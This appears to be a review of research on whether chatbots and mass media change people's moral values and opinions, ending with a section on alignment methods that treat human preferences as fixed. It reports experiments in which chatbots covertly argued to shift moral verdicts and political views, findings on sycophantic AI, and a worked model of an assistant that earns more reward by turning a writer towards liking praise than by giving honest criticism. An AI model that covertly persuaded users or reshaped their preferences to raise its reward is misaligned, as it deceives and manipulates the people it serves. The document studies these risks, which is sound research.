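*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong read eight short cases, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For each case, they rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated it again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating without revealing that aim. To make people stricter, it brought up things such as irreversible harm, and to make them more lenient, it brought up the pressure the wrongdoer was under. In the other four, a different chatbot made small talk, for example about whether the person preferred dogs or cats. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the cases once more.

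| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter verdict (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient verdict (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Case not discussed (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the second and third ratings did not differ significantly.

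The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, down if they were above 5 and up if they were below. Ratings tend to move that way even without a chatbot, because of a statistical effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a woman's settled view of a case is 6, but depending on her mood she is equally likely to answer 5, 6 or 7. After she answers 7, her next answer will average 6, a drop of one point without any persuasion.

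The bottom row of the table doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because it combines cases that people first rated high with cases they first rated low, so falls and rises partly cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the undiscussed cases into those with first ratings above 5 and below 5. Just after the conversations, ratings had changed significantly more in the discussed cases, in both directions, so regression can't explain the immediate effect.

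The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. At the follow-up, ratings of the cases the chatbot had argued about stayed where the conversation had left them, which Teng and colleagues take as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But ratings had also fallen in the undiscussed cases that started above 5, so the difference between the two sets of cases had shrunk. Teng and colleagues do not report the decisive comparison, which is whether ratings fell further from the first session to the follow-up in the discussed cases than in undiscussed cases that started equally high. The shift towards stricter verdicts was larger, at about 1.5 points, but it comes from only 26 people.

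Even the immediate change may not have come from the chatbot's arguments. Nobody discussed the comparison cases, and five minutes of considering a case from several sides could make anyone's verdict more moderate. Randomly choosing which way the chatbot argued in each case would have solved both problems and shown whether a chatbot can make moral views more extreme. For political views, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their opinions for up to 21 days, but did not increase it even when researchers instructed the AI to strengthen those opinions.

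A Japanese experiment has a similar weakness. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people about two versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save five. They then showed each person an argument from ChatGPT against their verdict. In one version 32% reversed their verdict, and in the other 37%. But everyone saw a counterargument, so we don't know how many would have switched if researchers had simply asked them to think again. People who had been less confident switched more often, but that could happen whether the argument persuaded them or they just reconsidered.

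People seem to be more influenced by an AI's moral judgements when it gives reasons for them. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had 165 people judge moral dilemmas. A control group answered without hearing other answers, while the rest first heard answers that mostly went against common moral opinion, either from actors posing as participants or from a robotic voice they believed to be an AI. When the voice justified its answers in a sentence or two, it influenced people about as much as the actors did. Its influence was clearly weaker when it gave no justification. The experiment measured only immediate conformity, and some participants may have gone along with an answer they did not believe.

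All of these experiments measured attitudes to particular cases. Someone who came to care less about fairness at work would presumably also want the manager punished less, but in the Hong Kong experiment the chatbot's overall effect on punishment ratings had disappeared after two weeks. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned only how immoral the act was. This explanation is reasonable, but it suggests that the conversations changed participants' answers to one question rather than a general standard.

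### Arguing from rules or from consequences

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, controlled for regression to the mean by randomly assigning people to one of two chatbots that argued in different directions. One reasoned from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences for everyone's welfare. In the first of two experiments, 124 people answered 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their chatbot before answering it again, and two weeks after that they answered all 20 alone again.

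Ten of the dilemmas describe a harmful act that does more good than harm, so the two theories disagree about it. In the other ten the harm is not worth it, and both theories reject the act. Comparing the answers gives each person separate scores for utilitarian and deontological thinking:

U = (share of acts rejected when the theories agree) − (share rejected when they disagree)

D = (share rejected when they disagree) / (1 − U)

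A woman who rejects nine of the ten acts that both theories condemn, and five of the ten that the theories disagree about, has U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83. If she later rejects only three of the disputed acts, U rises to 0.6 while D falls only slightly, to 0.75. The method therefore distinguishes a person who now cares more about consequences from one who has only stopped caring about rules.

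Just after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontological thinking than the other group. Those who had talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on utilitarian thinking. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Even a difference of 0.53 is large for a single session with a chatbot. It puts the average person in the higher-scoring group above about 70% of the other group.

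Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the principles. This may be right, but the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas people had already discussed. Someone who remembers a good argument about a dilemma can repeat their answer without applying the principle anywhere else. New dilemmas would have tested whether people did apply it more widely. The experiment also had no group that never talked to a chatbot, so it shows how far apart the two groups ended up but not how much each group would have changed anyway.

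The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a comparison group who answered the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, people who used the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological thinking, and people who used the outcome-based one scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian thinking. This confirms the immediate effect, but the experiment had no follow-up.

Participants then gave their views on 11 proposed policies that the dilemma discussions had not been designed to address, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and a ban on private gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues estimated each chatbot's indirect influence by multiplying its effect on people's moral scores by the association between those scores and support for each policy. On this estimate, the rule-based chatbot raised people's deontological scores and so made them less willing to vote for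 each of the 11 policies. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any of them. Lyu and colleagues had expected this, because people who worry about breaking moral rules may be reluctant to endorse any controversial change.

If the policy result is real, it is the best sign in these experiments that the conversations changed something more general than verdicts on the cases discussed. But the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, not the moral scores. For abortion, the estimated loss of support was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Religious people may both score high on deontological thinking and oppose abortion. If so, a chatbot could raise someone's score without changing her view of abortion. Comparing average support between people who used the chatbot and people who did not would be more convincing. All 11 policies were also new, so supporting any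 of them meant accepting a change, and greater caution about change in general would have produced the same pattern.

### Chatbots with no view to promote

Most people who ask a chatbot about a difficult decision use one that has not been instructed to change their morals. Rahman and colleagues told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to act as "thinking partners" and help people reason about a dilemma without recommending anything or promoting any value. In one dilemma, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a place that suited their partner. Participants wrote advice for that person and then filled in a version of Schwartz's questionnaire.

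The outcome was the importance of personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) minus the importance of social values (conservation and self-transcendence). Conversation with a chatbot raised this score by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51), compared with reading a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma. All three models had similar effects. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) increased the most.

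People's ratings for self-transcendence, which includes caring about others, hardly fell, but it became relatively less important because they rated other values higher. Researchers also usually subtract each person's average answer from their ratings, which makes some scores fall whenever others rise.

A few minutes later, after everyone had worked through a new dilemma without AI, the chatbot groups differed from the comparison group by only −0.06 to +0.08 points. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small lasting change, but most of the effect had clearly gone. The conversations probably made people think more about their personal ambitions while they considered the earlier dilemma, as a job interview might. They also took almost four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time may explain part of the initial difference.

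Chatbots can also influence people by flattering them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people became less willing to repair a conflict with someone after discussing it with an AI that tended to take their side. The flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than the comparison AI. This could have shifted people's attention towards themselves, much as the thinking partners seem to have done. However, the study measured people's intentions, not their value priorities.

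### Eight weeks of hidden argument

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the researchers built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants a chatbot that would argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening. The others used the ordinary version for the same eight weeks, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

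| Effect on views of basic income | All questions combined (standard deviations) | Support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The one-point effect was not statistically significant. It was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a suitable opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw its argument. Openings were rare even though Velez and colleagues had picked a topic that comes up in talk about jobs and money, and had added features to the service that encouraged such talk.

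When the argument did appear, it was weak. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among people who received a persuasive message, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, yet their views changed no more. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

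Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it ended, when it was probably strongest. An earlier part of their study suggests how fast such effects fade. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version improved people's opinion of social media by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall by about 40% in three weeks, from 0.36 to 0.22, which is still six times the effect of the hidden argument.

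Other studies confirm that chatbots are very persuasive when people argue with them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested 19,145 people and found that chatbots changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give their own money to Save the Children, so it influenced what people did as well as what they said in surveys.

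Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage to how much information it can supply quickly. After coaching, human experts did as well as an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This fits Stigler and Becker's theory, since new facts can change a voter's opinion without changing what she wants. The information does not have to be true to persuade. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, though corrections afterwards reversed the rise.

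*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which all participants debated an AI on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to persuade it.

### Why some changes lasted and others did not

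The Hong Kong students knew that they were discussing the manager and his relative, and only the chatbot's aim was secret. In the basic income study, by contrast, the American voters were usually talking about something else when basic income came up. The side experiment on social media was more like the Hong Kong study, because people knew the topic but not that the chatbot was biased, and it also found an effect weeks later. It is stronger evidence that such effects last, because it was much larger and the comparison group discussed the same topic. A chatbot can therefore still persuade people when its aim is secret, but a passing remark in a conversation about something else has little effect.

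The persuasion was also not completely hidden. Users of the chatbot that argued about basic income were slightly more likely than others to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Teng and colleagues inferred that their participants had not noticed the manipulation from the fact that they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but people can like a chatbot and still suspect it of having an agenda.

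The difference between verdicts and values helps explain why the effect of the thinking partners disappeared so quickly. Teng and Lyu asked people about the same cases again, so remembering an argument was enough to produce a lasting effect. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and asked about values in general, so an argument about the previous dilemma was of little use. Their chatbots also had not argued for anything, so people had fewer arguments to remember. The experiments differ in both respects, so we can't tell which matters more. Giving Lyu's participants Schwartz's questionnaire at the two-week follow-up would have shown whether a chatbot that argues for a principle can change people's priorities for longer than one that does not.

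A chatbot can also change people's decisions by appealing to values they already have. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them advice from three AI advisers. When asked which adviser they would consult, people most often chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. For example, this adviser might tell a parent who puts family first to take a promotion, because the extra money will help her care for her children. If she accepts the advice, she changes her decision but values family as much as before.

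In ordinary use, the main obstacle to political persuasion by chatbots is that people seldom talk to them about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. This may be why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's persuasive power in experiments has carried over to the real world.

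Values may be more open to a chatbot's influence than political opinions, because users bring up personal dilemmas themselves. Someone who asks whether to forgive a friend or move away from an ageing parent has already raised the subject, whereas the basic income chatbot had to wait for an opening. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of use in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people discussed relationships with an AI every day for five days. They measured how close participants felt to the AI, how much they told it about themselves and whether they wanted its advice, but not whether loyalty, independence or their own success had become more important to them.

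## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Across these cases, behaviour changed more often than anything else, but researchers also measured behaviour far more often than values.

| Case | Audience | What researchers measured, and when | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Townspeople of all ages | Towns' official religion, up to 1600 | Behaviour, mainly of rulers and councils |
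| Eighteenth-century novels | Readers, few of them peasants | Readers' letters and laws on torture | Attitudes to torture, with no proof that novels were the cause |
| Nazi radio | Mostly adults | Votes and denunciations, within weeks or years | Behaviour |
| Childhood under the Nazis | Children and young people | Antisemitism, about 60 years later | Attitudes, probably through schools and youth groups rather than radio |
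| Superman broadcasts | Mostly children aged 3 to 17 | Views on civil rights and friendships, 18 to 34 years later | Attitudes and behaviour |
| Hate radio in Rwanda | General population | Prosecutions for violence in 1994 | Behaviour |
| *New Dawn* | Adults | Interview answers and group decisions, after a year | Probably perceived norms, and behaviour |
| Audio drama in Mexico | Residents of one town | Survey answers and a petition, within days | Perceived norms and behaviour |
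| Cable television in India | Women aged 15 or over | Survey answers, within about a year | Reported attitudes and behaviour |
| Globo in Brazil | Women of childbearing age | Births, up to 1991 | Behaviour |
| Western television in East Germany | All ages | Political support, spending and beliefs about success, up to ten years after reunification | Attitudes, behaviour and factual beliefs |
| Great American Values Test | Television viewers | Value rankings and donations, within weeks or months | Value priorities and behaviour |
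| Social media experiments | Adults | Mostly political attitudes, within weeks | A few attitudes, and perceived norms |
| Chatbot experiments | Adults | Moral judgements and values, within minutes or weeks | Moral judgements for two weeks, value priorities for minutes |

Researchers measured value priorities directly in only two of these cases, the Great American Values Test and one of the chatbot experiments. Priorities changed in both, but as far as anyone knows, the changes did not last long. In the other cases, values may or may not have changed.

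The changes that lasted for decades appeared in people who were children at the time. This fits Inglehart's theory, but researchers seldom followed up with adults years later. Surveying the same adults repeatedly can show whether their views usually settle.

### How often adults change their minds

In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Either many adults had changed their minds or younger people with different views had replaced older ones. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) looked for lasting change in 183 attitudes and behaviours among Americans interviewed three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

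They compared two models of how a person answers. In the active updating model, she starts from her last answer and adjusts it for whatever has happened since:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

In the settled dispositions model, events (v) push her away from a fixed tendency U only temporarily:

yₜ = U + vₜ

Suppose she opposes a policy in the first interview and supports it in the second. If she has updated her view, she will probably support the policy again in the third. If her view is settled, the two earlier answers are equally good clues to the next one. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

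expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

where α is a constant, β reflects how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the more recent of them. A φ of 0.5 means no sign of lasting change, and a higher φ means that at least some people changed lastingly.

One question was whether a woman pregnant after rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would have given their new answer again in the third interview. 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have made a lasting change.

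About 40% of the questions showed no lasting change. On most of the others, less than 1% of people made a lasting change, and the share never exceeded 5%. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, found even more stability with a different method. They analysed the three groups of respondents separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and group. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and a model of active updating in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions showed updating in every group, and one of them was about reading a newspaper. Americans were thus making lasting changes to their media habits while most of their opinions remained stable.

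These results don't contradict the experiments in which a broadcast or a chatbot changed people for a few weeks, because such a change would look temporary in interviews two years apart. Small lasting changes can also add up. If a different 1% of people changed their minds in the same direction every two years, opinion would move by 10 percentage points in 20 years.

Gay rights were the clearest exception, with lasting change on all six questions. Kiley and Vaisey had predicted this for adults of all ages, because Democratic leaders began to support gay marriage in these years and some Republican leaders followed. Support for legalising marijuana also grew, but mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. Adults may therefore revise even long-held moral views when public figures visibly change sides, although Kiley and Vaisey did not measure what people had seen or heard in the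 media.

The evidence that young adults change more is mixed. Of the 108 questions with any lasting change, 22 showed a consistent difference by age. Younger people changed more on 14 and older people on 8. On political ideology and trust in other people, lasting change disappeared after age 30. Many other opinions may have settled before 18, the youngest age in the survey.

The method can miss shifts shared by the whole population, which matters for mass media. If television made every American slightly more tolerant, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would stay at 0.5. Vaisey and Kiley partly addressed this with a stricter model that also assumed no change in the average. It fitted 83% of the combinations acceptably, so large shared shifts within four years were probably rare.

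Longer studies have found only slightly more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and found that adults changed lastingly, but only a little compared with the differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reports a similar result for 609 questions from seven surveys.

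Most of these questions concern attitudes and habits rather than values. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) tracked the values of 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. Values changed mainly among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study. Inglehart's theory predicts this, but many of the Millennials were also starting jobs and families, so the study does not show that media contributed to the change.

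### Global media and national values

If media change values, the worldwide spread of American films and television might be expected to make countries more alike. Norris and Inglehart (2009), in *Cosmopolitan Communications*, compared four predictions:

- **Convergence:** countries adopt similar values, usually Western ones.
- **Polarization:** people who feel threatened by foreign values reject them and defend their own more strongly.
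- **Fusion:** people combine foreign and local ideas into something new.
- **Firewalls:** barriers such as censorship, trade restrictions and poverty keep most foreign influence out, so national cultures survive.

Norris and Inglehart favoured the firewall model. They used the World Values Survey, which covered 90 societies between 1981 and 2007, to compare people who regularly used the news media, books or the internet with people who did not. Media users were less religious, more liberal about sex and more supportive of equality between men and women. These differences were mostly larger in countries open to foreign media, as the firewall model predicts. Media users were also more trusting of outsiders but more nationalistic, which doesn't fit well with the idea that global media simply spread a cosmopolitan outlook.

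Schäfer (2010), in *Book review*, objects that Norris and Inglehart never measured what the media contained, but assumed that media in open countries promoted the values they found there. Most of their comparisons also came from a single round of the survey, so liberal people may have followed the news more to begin with. Such people would also find more news they liked in open countries, which could explain why the differences were larger there.

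Norris and Inglehart also followed 11 countries from 1981 to 2005. Values changed in all of them, but large differences remained between more and less open societies. Norris and Inglehart thought polarization described this pattern better than convergence.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this on a larger scale, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they calculated the spread of national averages in each round of the survey. The spread grew for 27 questions, including by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

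The main divide was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries became more alike, and the divergence slowed. Many of the questions are about particular practices such as divorce, so they measure attitudes rather than values, but the one about obedience comes close to measuring a value.

Values diverged during these decades even as satellite television and the internet spread, so the simple convergence theory looks wrong. But media may still have had a common effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both populations became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Foreign media could have produced this pattern by encouraging tolerance in both places, but more strongly in Canada.

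Jackson and Medvedev did not measure media use. They note that people often prefer local programmes, and they see no clear evidence that watching foreign ones makes people accept foreign values. Education might matter more. The London School of Economics describes a study of 95 countries in which more educated people had values closer to Americans'. But educated people also tend to be richer, so schooling may not be the cause.

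In *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, Thomas Talhelm, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, argues that cultures may diverge because wealth and technology give people more choices, and people choose according to the values their culture already has. In China, for example, differences in divorce and living arrangements between rice-growing and wheat-growing regions widened between 1990 and 2020. Stigler and Becker could accept this account, since people would be using new means to act on old preferences. It is better at explaining how people live than why Australians and Pakistanis moved in opposite directions on obedience.

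The evidence on Nazi radio suggests another possible explanation. The broadcasts worked best where antisemitism was already strong and backfired where antisemitism was weak. If audiences react to foreign programmes in the same way, a single programme could push two countries' values further apart.

### Six ways technology can change morality

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes six mechanisms by which technology can change what people consider good or right and how they act on it. Its definition of moral change includes norms and behaviour as well as values. The table matches each mechanism to the case that fits it best.

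| Mechanism | Their example | Closest case here |
|---|---|---|
| Changing people's options | Ventilators keep organs usable after brain death | Western television gave East Germans another way to spend the evening |
| Changing the costs of a decision | Contraception makes sex outside marriage less risky | Likes and shares reward outrage on Twitter |
| Enabling new relationships | Robots may become companions | People discuss personal problems with an AI every day |
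| Changing what people expect of each other | Email makes colleagues expect quick replies | Indian women needed permission for fewer outings after cable arrived |
| Changing the balance of power | Citizens film police brutality | Mobile internet helped voters learn about corruption |
| Changing perception | Ultrasound changes how parents see a foetus | Novels let readers imagine a servant girl's feelings |

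Several mechanisms usually operate together, and Danaher and Sætra do not rank them. They point out that people must notice a new option, or notice that an existing one has become easier, before it can affect their morals, so perception plays some part in all six mechanisms. Most research on communication media concerns perception, because media mainly give people information and show them how others live.

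New options can change people's behaviour without changing their values, and so can making existing options easier or less risky, but contraception suggests how values might then change too. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that it cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from at least 85% to under 5%. Sex outside marriage became less risky, and people gradually stopped condemning it. According to the economist Marina Adshade, whom they cite, the stigma of having a child outside marriage then weakened too. Smaller families in Brazil could have come to seem normal and then desirable in a similar way, but La Ferrara and colleagues had no data on values to test this.

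*Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) suggests that technology can undermine a moral practice without persuading anyone. British aristocrats had long fought duels with swords, which took years of training, and moral arguments against duelling had achieved little. Pistols then let middle-class men fight duels too, and duelling lost its value as a mark of aristocratic honour. But the historian Robert Shoemaker, whose research the paper uses, doubts this explanation because most duellists in his London records were still gentlemen in the late eighteenth century.

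Hopster and colleagues also argue that the plough encouraged a division of labour between men and women that developed into unequal gender norms and lasted for centuries. No experiment could detect such a slow effect. But they chose their four cases partly because technology seemed to have played a part, so the cases illustrate how technology can change morals but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

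Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) argue in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* that the list of mechanisms also leaves out the concepts people use to make sense of a new situation. Ventilators kept patients' hearts beating after their brains had irreversibly stopped working. The concept of "brain death", which spread after a Harvard committee's report in 1968, let doctors regard these patients as dead and so justify removing their organs. On this view, concepts help determine what moral effect the six mechanisms have, rather than being a seventh. They can also slow change, for instance if people continue to apply the concept of moral rights only to humans and not to AI systems.

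The concept of the "rights of man" may have worked this way in eighteenth-century France. A reader could weep for Julie without drawing any conclusion about the law, and would have needed the concept of rights to turn that sympathy into a political demand. If so, the influence of a medium is harder to date, since a novel might affect politics only years later, once its readers had learned the concept.

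### Separating the medium from its content

When cable television reached a village, people got a new medium and new stories at the same time, so comparing villages with and without cable cannot separate the effects of the two. Researchers have to change the message within the same medium to measure the effect of content, and deliver the same message in different ways to measure the effect of the medium.

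The evidence that a technology's effect depends on its content is fairly strong. The effect of German radio on the Nazi vote reversed when the political content of the broadcasts reversed. In Rwanda, the station that broadcast hate speech increased violence, while the more moderate government station did not. Chatbots that argued from rules moved people's moral judgements in a different direction from chatbots that argued from consequences.

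There is less evidence on the medium itself. The Mexican drama seemed to affect perceived norms only when neighbours could hear it together, and AI lost its advantage over coached human experts when it had to write like a human. So the medium may have more influence on how much people are persuaded, and on whether they know that others have heard the same thing, than on which values they move towards.

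But a medium also influences what content people get. Brazilian novelas showed small families partly to limit the number of characters, and X's algorithm favoured political activists. A broadcaster could have filled Indian cable channels with serials about large, obedient families, but companies had commercial reasons to make other programmes, and the effect of cable on villagers partly reflects those reasons.

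### Two opposite biases

Researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, which makes media look more powerful than they are. Suppose a programme changes attitudes by 0.05 standard deviations, and small studies estimate this effect with a standard error of 0.10. An estimate has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results in the expected direction, every published estimate will be at least about four times the true effect.

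This problem is probably worse for the small studies of Indian villages and of reading fiction than for the large experiments on Facebook and on hidden persuasion by chatbots, where the researchers published results close to zero.

Comparisons within one society have the opposite bias, because they miss changes that reach everyone. Suppose a serial raises support for girls' education by 10 points in villages with a signal. If conversation, newspapers and teachers spread its influence to villages without a signal and raise support there by eight points, researchers will find a difference of only two.

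Some changes are shared even between countries. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson reports that norms in 90 societies have generally become more permissive over about twenty years, although norms about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour have become stricter. Media may have contributed, but so may wealth, schooling and city life, and comparing neighbouring villages could not show how much each mattered.

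These two biases do not cancel out. In the serial example, a small study might report a difference of 4 points when the true difference is 2. The published figure would then be twice the true difference, but still less than half of the 10 points by which the serial had changed opinion.

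## Alignment methods that treat human preferences as fixed

Engineers who want an AI system to act as people wish usually start with a record of what people have chosen or approved. They use it to estimate a reward function, a formal rule that scores outcomes, and then train the system to earn a high score. Stigler and Becker held that the function behind people's choices never changes. Few AI researchers would go that far, but their models often don't allow for changes in a person's preferences, especially changes caused by the AI system itself.

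### Three ways to learn what people want

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out a method called inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse version starts from a person's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers usually allow for mistakes by assuming

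P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

where P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, U(c) is how good she expects it to be, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always picks the best.

Suppose a woman watches a documentary on 80 of her first 100 evenings with a new television and a soap opera on the other 20. Over the next 100 evenings, she watches 20 documentaries and 80 soap operas. A method that assumes a single U pools the two periods and infers that she likes both equally, which was not true in either period. It also can't show whether watching soap operas made her like them more. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the same point about chatbots, since a user's next request may partly reflect the replies she has already received.

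In the assistance game, which two groups of researchers introduced in 2014 and 2016, the machine works with a human instead of only observing. They share one reward, but only the human knows what it is. A kitchen robot, for example, might score a point whenever its owner likes her dinner, and have to infer from her behaviour whether she wants curry or soup. If she takes the pan away, the robot has probably misjudged what she wants, so it has a reason to let her take it. This reason to accept correction is the idea's main attraction for AI safety.

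In the formal version, set out in *AssistanceZero* (2025), the game draws the human's preferences once, at the start, and hides them from the assistant. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the assistant, though uncertain about what the human wants, is still working towards a fixed model of her preferences. Newer work only partly relaxes this assumption. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026), preferences may change in every round, but the whole sequence is settled before play begins, so they cannot change in response to what the assistant does. The paper also proves that there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences respond to earlier rounds. That proof concerns an adversary who changes the preferences in the most unhelpful way, so real people may be easier to assist.

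Today's chatbots owe more to a third method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and developers fit a reward to their choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the usual formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters prefer answer A to answer B in 73% of comparisons, the estimated difference in reward is 1. Developers then train the model to produce answers with a high reward, with a penalty for departing from its earlier behavior. The formula has no term for when a rater judged the answers or how earlier answers had affected her.

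Current practice is more mixed. Some developers skip the separate reward and train the model directly on pairs of answers, and many add tasks with answers that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company rewards, including correct answers, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave. Whether an answer is correct or follows a written rule doesn't depend on what users currently want, so the assumption of fixed preferences now mainly affects the part of training that relies on people's approval.

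### When the system can change the reward

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and one reward function R. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person to this model. Their version has a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, and the rule becomes

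T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The system's action now affects both the world and the person who judges it. θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so the model covers changes in attitudes and perceived norms too.

A system that learns from people's reactions as they occur is in effect maximising

R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + … + R_θ(H−1)

where each step is scored by the person as she is at that step, and H is the horizon, or the number of steps that count.

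Suppose a writer shows an AI assistant one chapter a week and rates its comments from 0 to 10. She wants honest criticism, but good criticism is hard to produce, so she gives it 6 on average. At first she finds praise empty and gives it 2, but after three weeks of nothing but praise she comes to enjoy it and gives it 9. Over H weeks, honest criticism earns 6H points, while praise earns 3 × 2 + 9 × (H − 3), or 9H − 21.

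| Weeks that count | Honest criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 24 |
| 7 | 42 | 42 |
| 10 | 60 | 69 |
| 52 | 312 | 447 |

Over a horizon of more than seven weeks, the assistant scores more points by changing the writer than by giving her what she asked for. By her original standards, ten weeks of praise are worth only 20 points. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever behaviour scores more points. Stigler and Becker might say that the writer's tastes never changed and that she only learned to enjoy praise, but the assistant would have the same incentive.

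Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after entering the second. If the system can get a higher average reward in the second state than it ever could in the first, influencing the person becomes the best strategy once the planning horizon is long enough.

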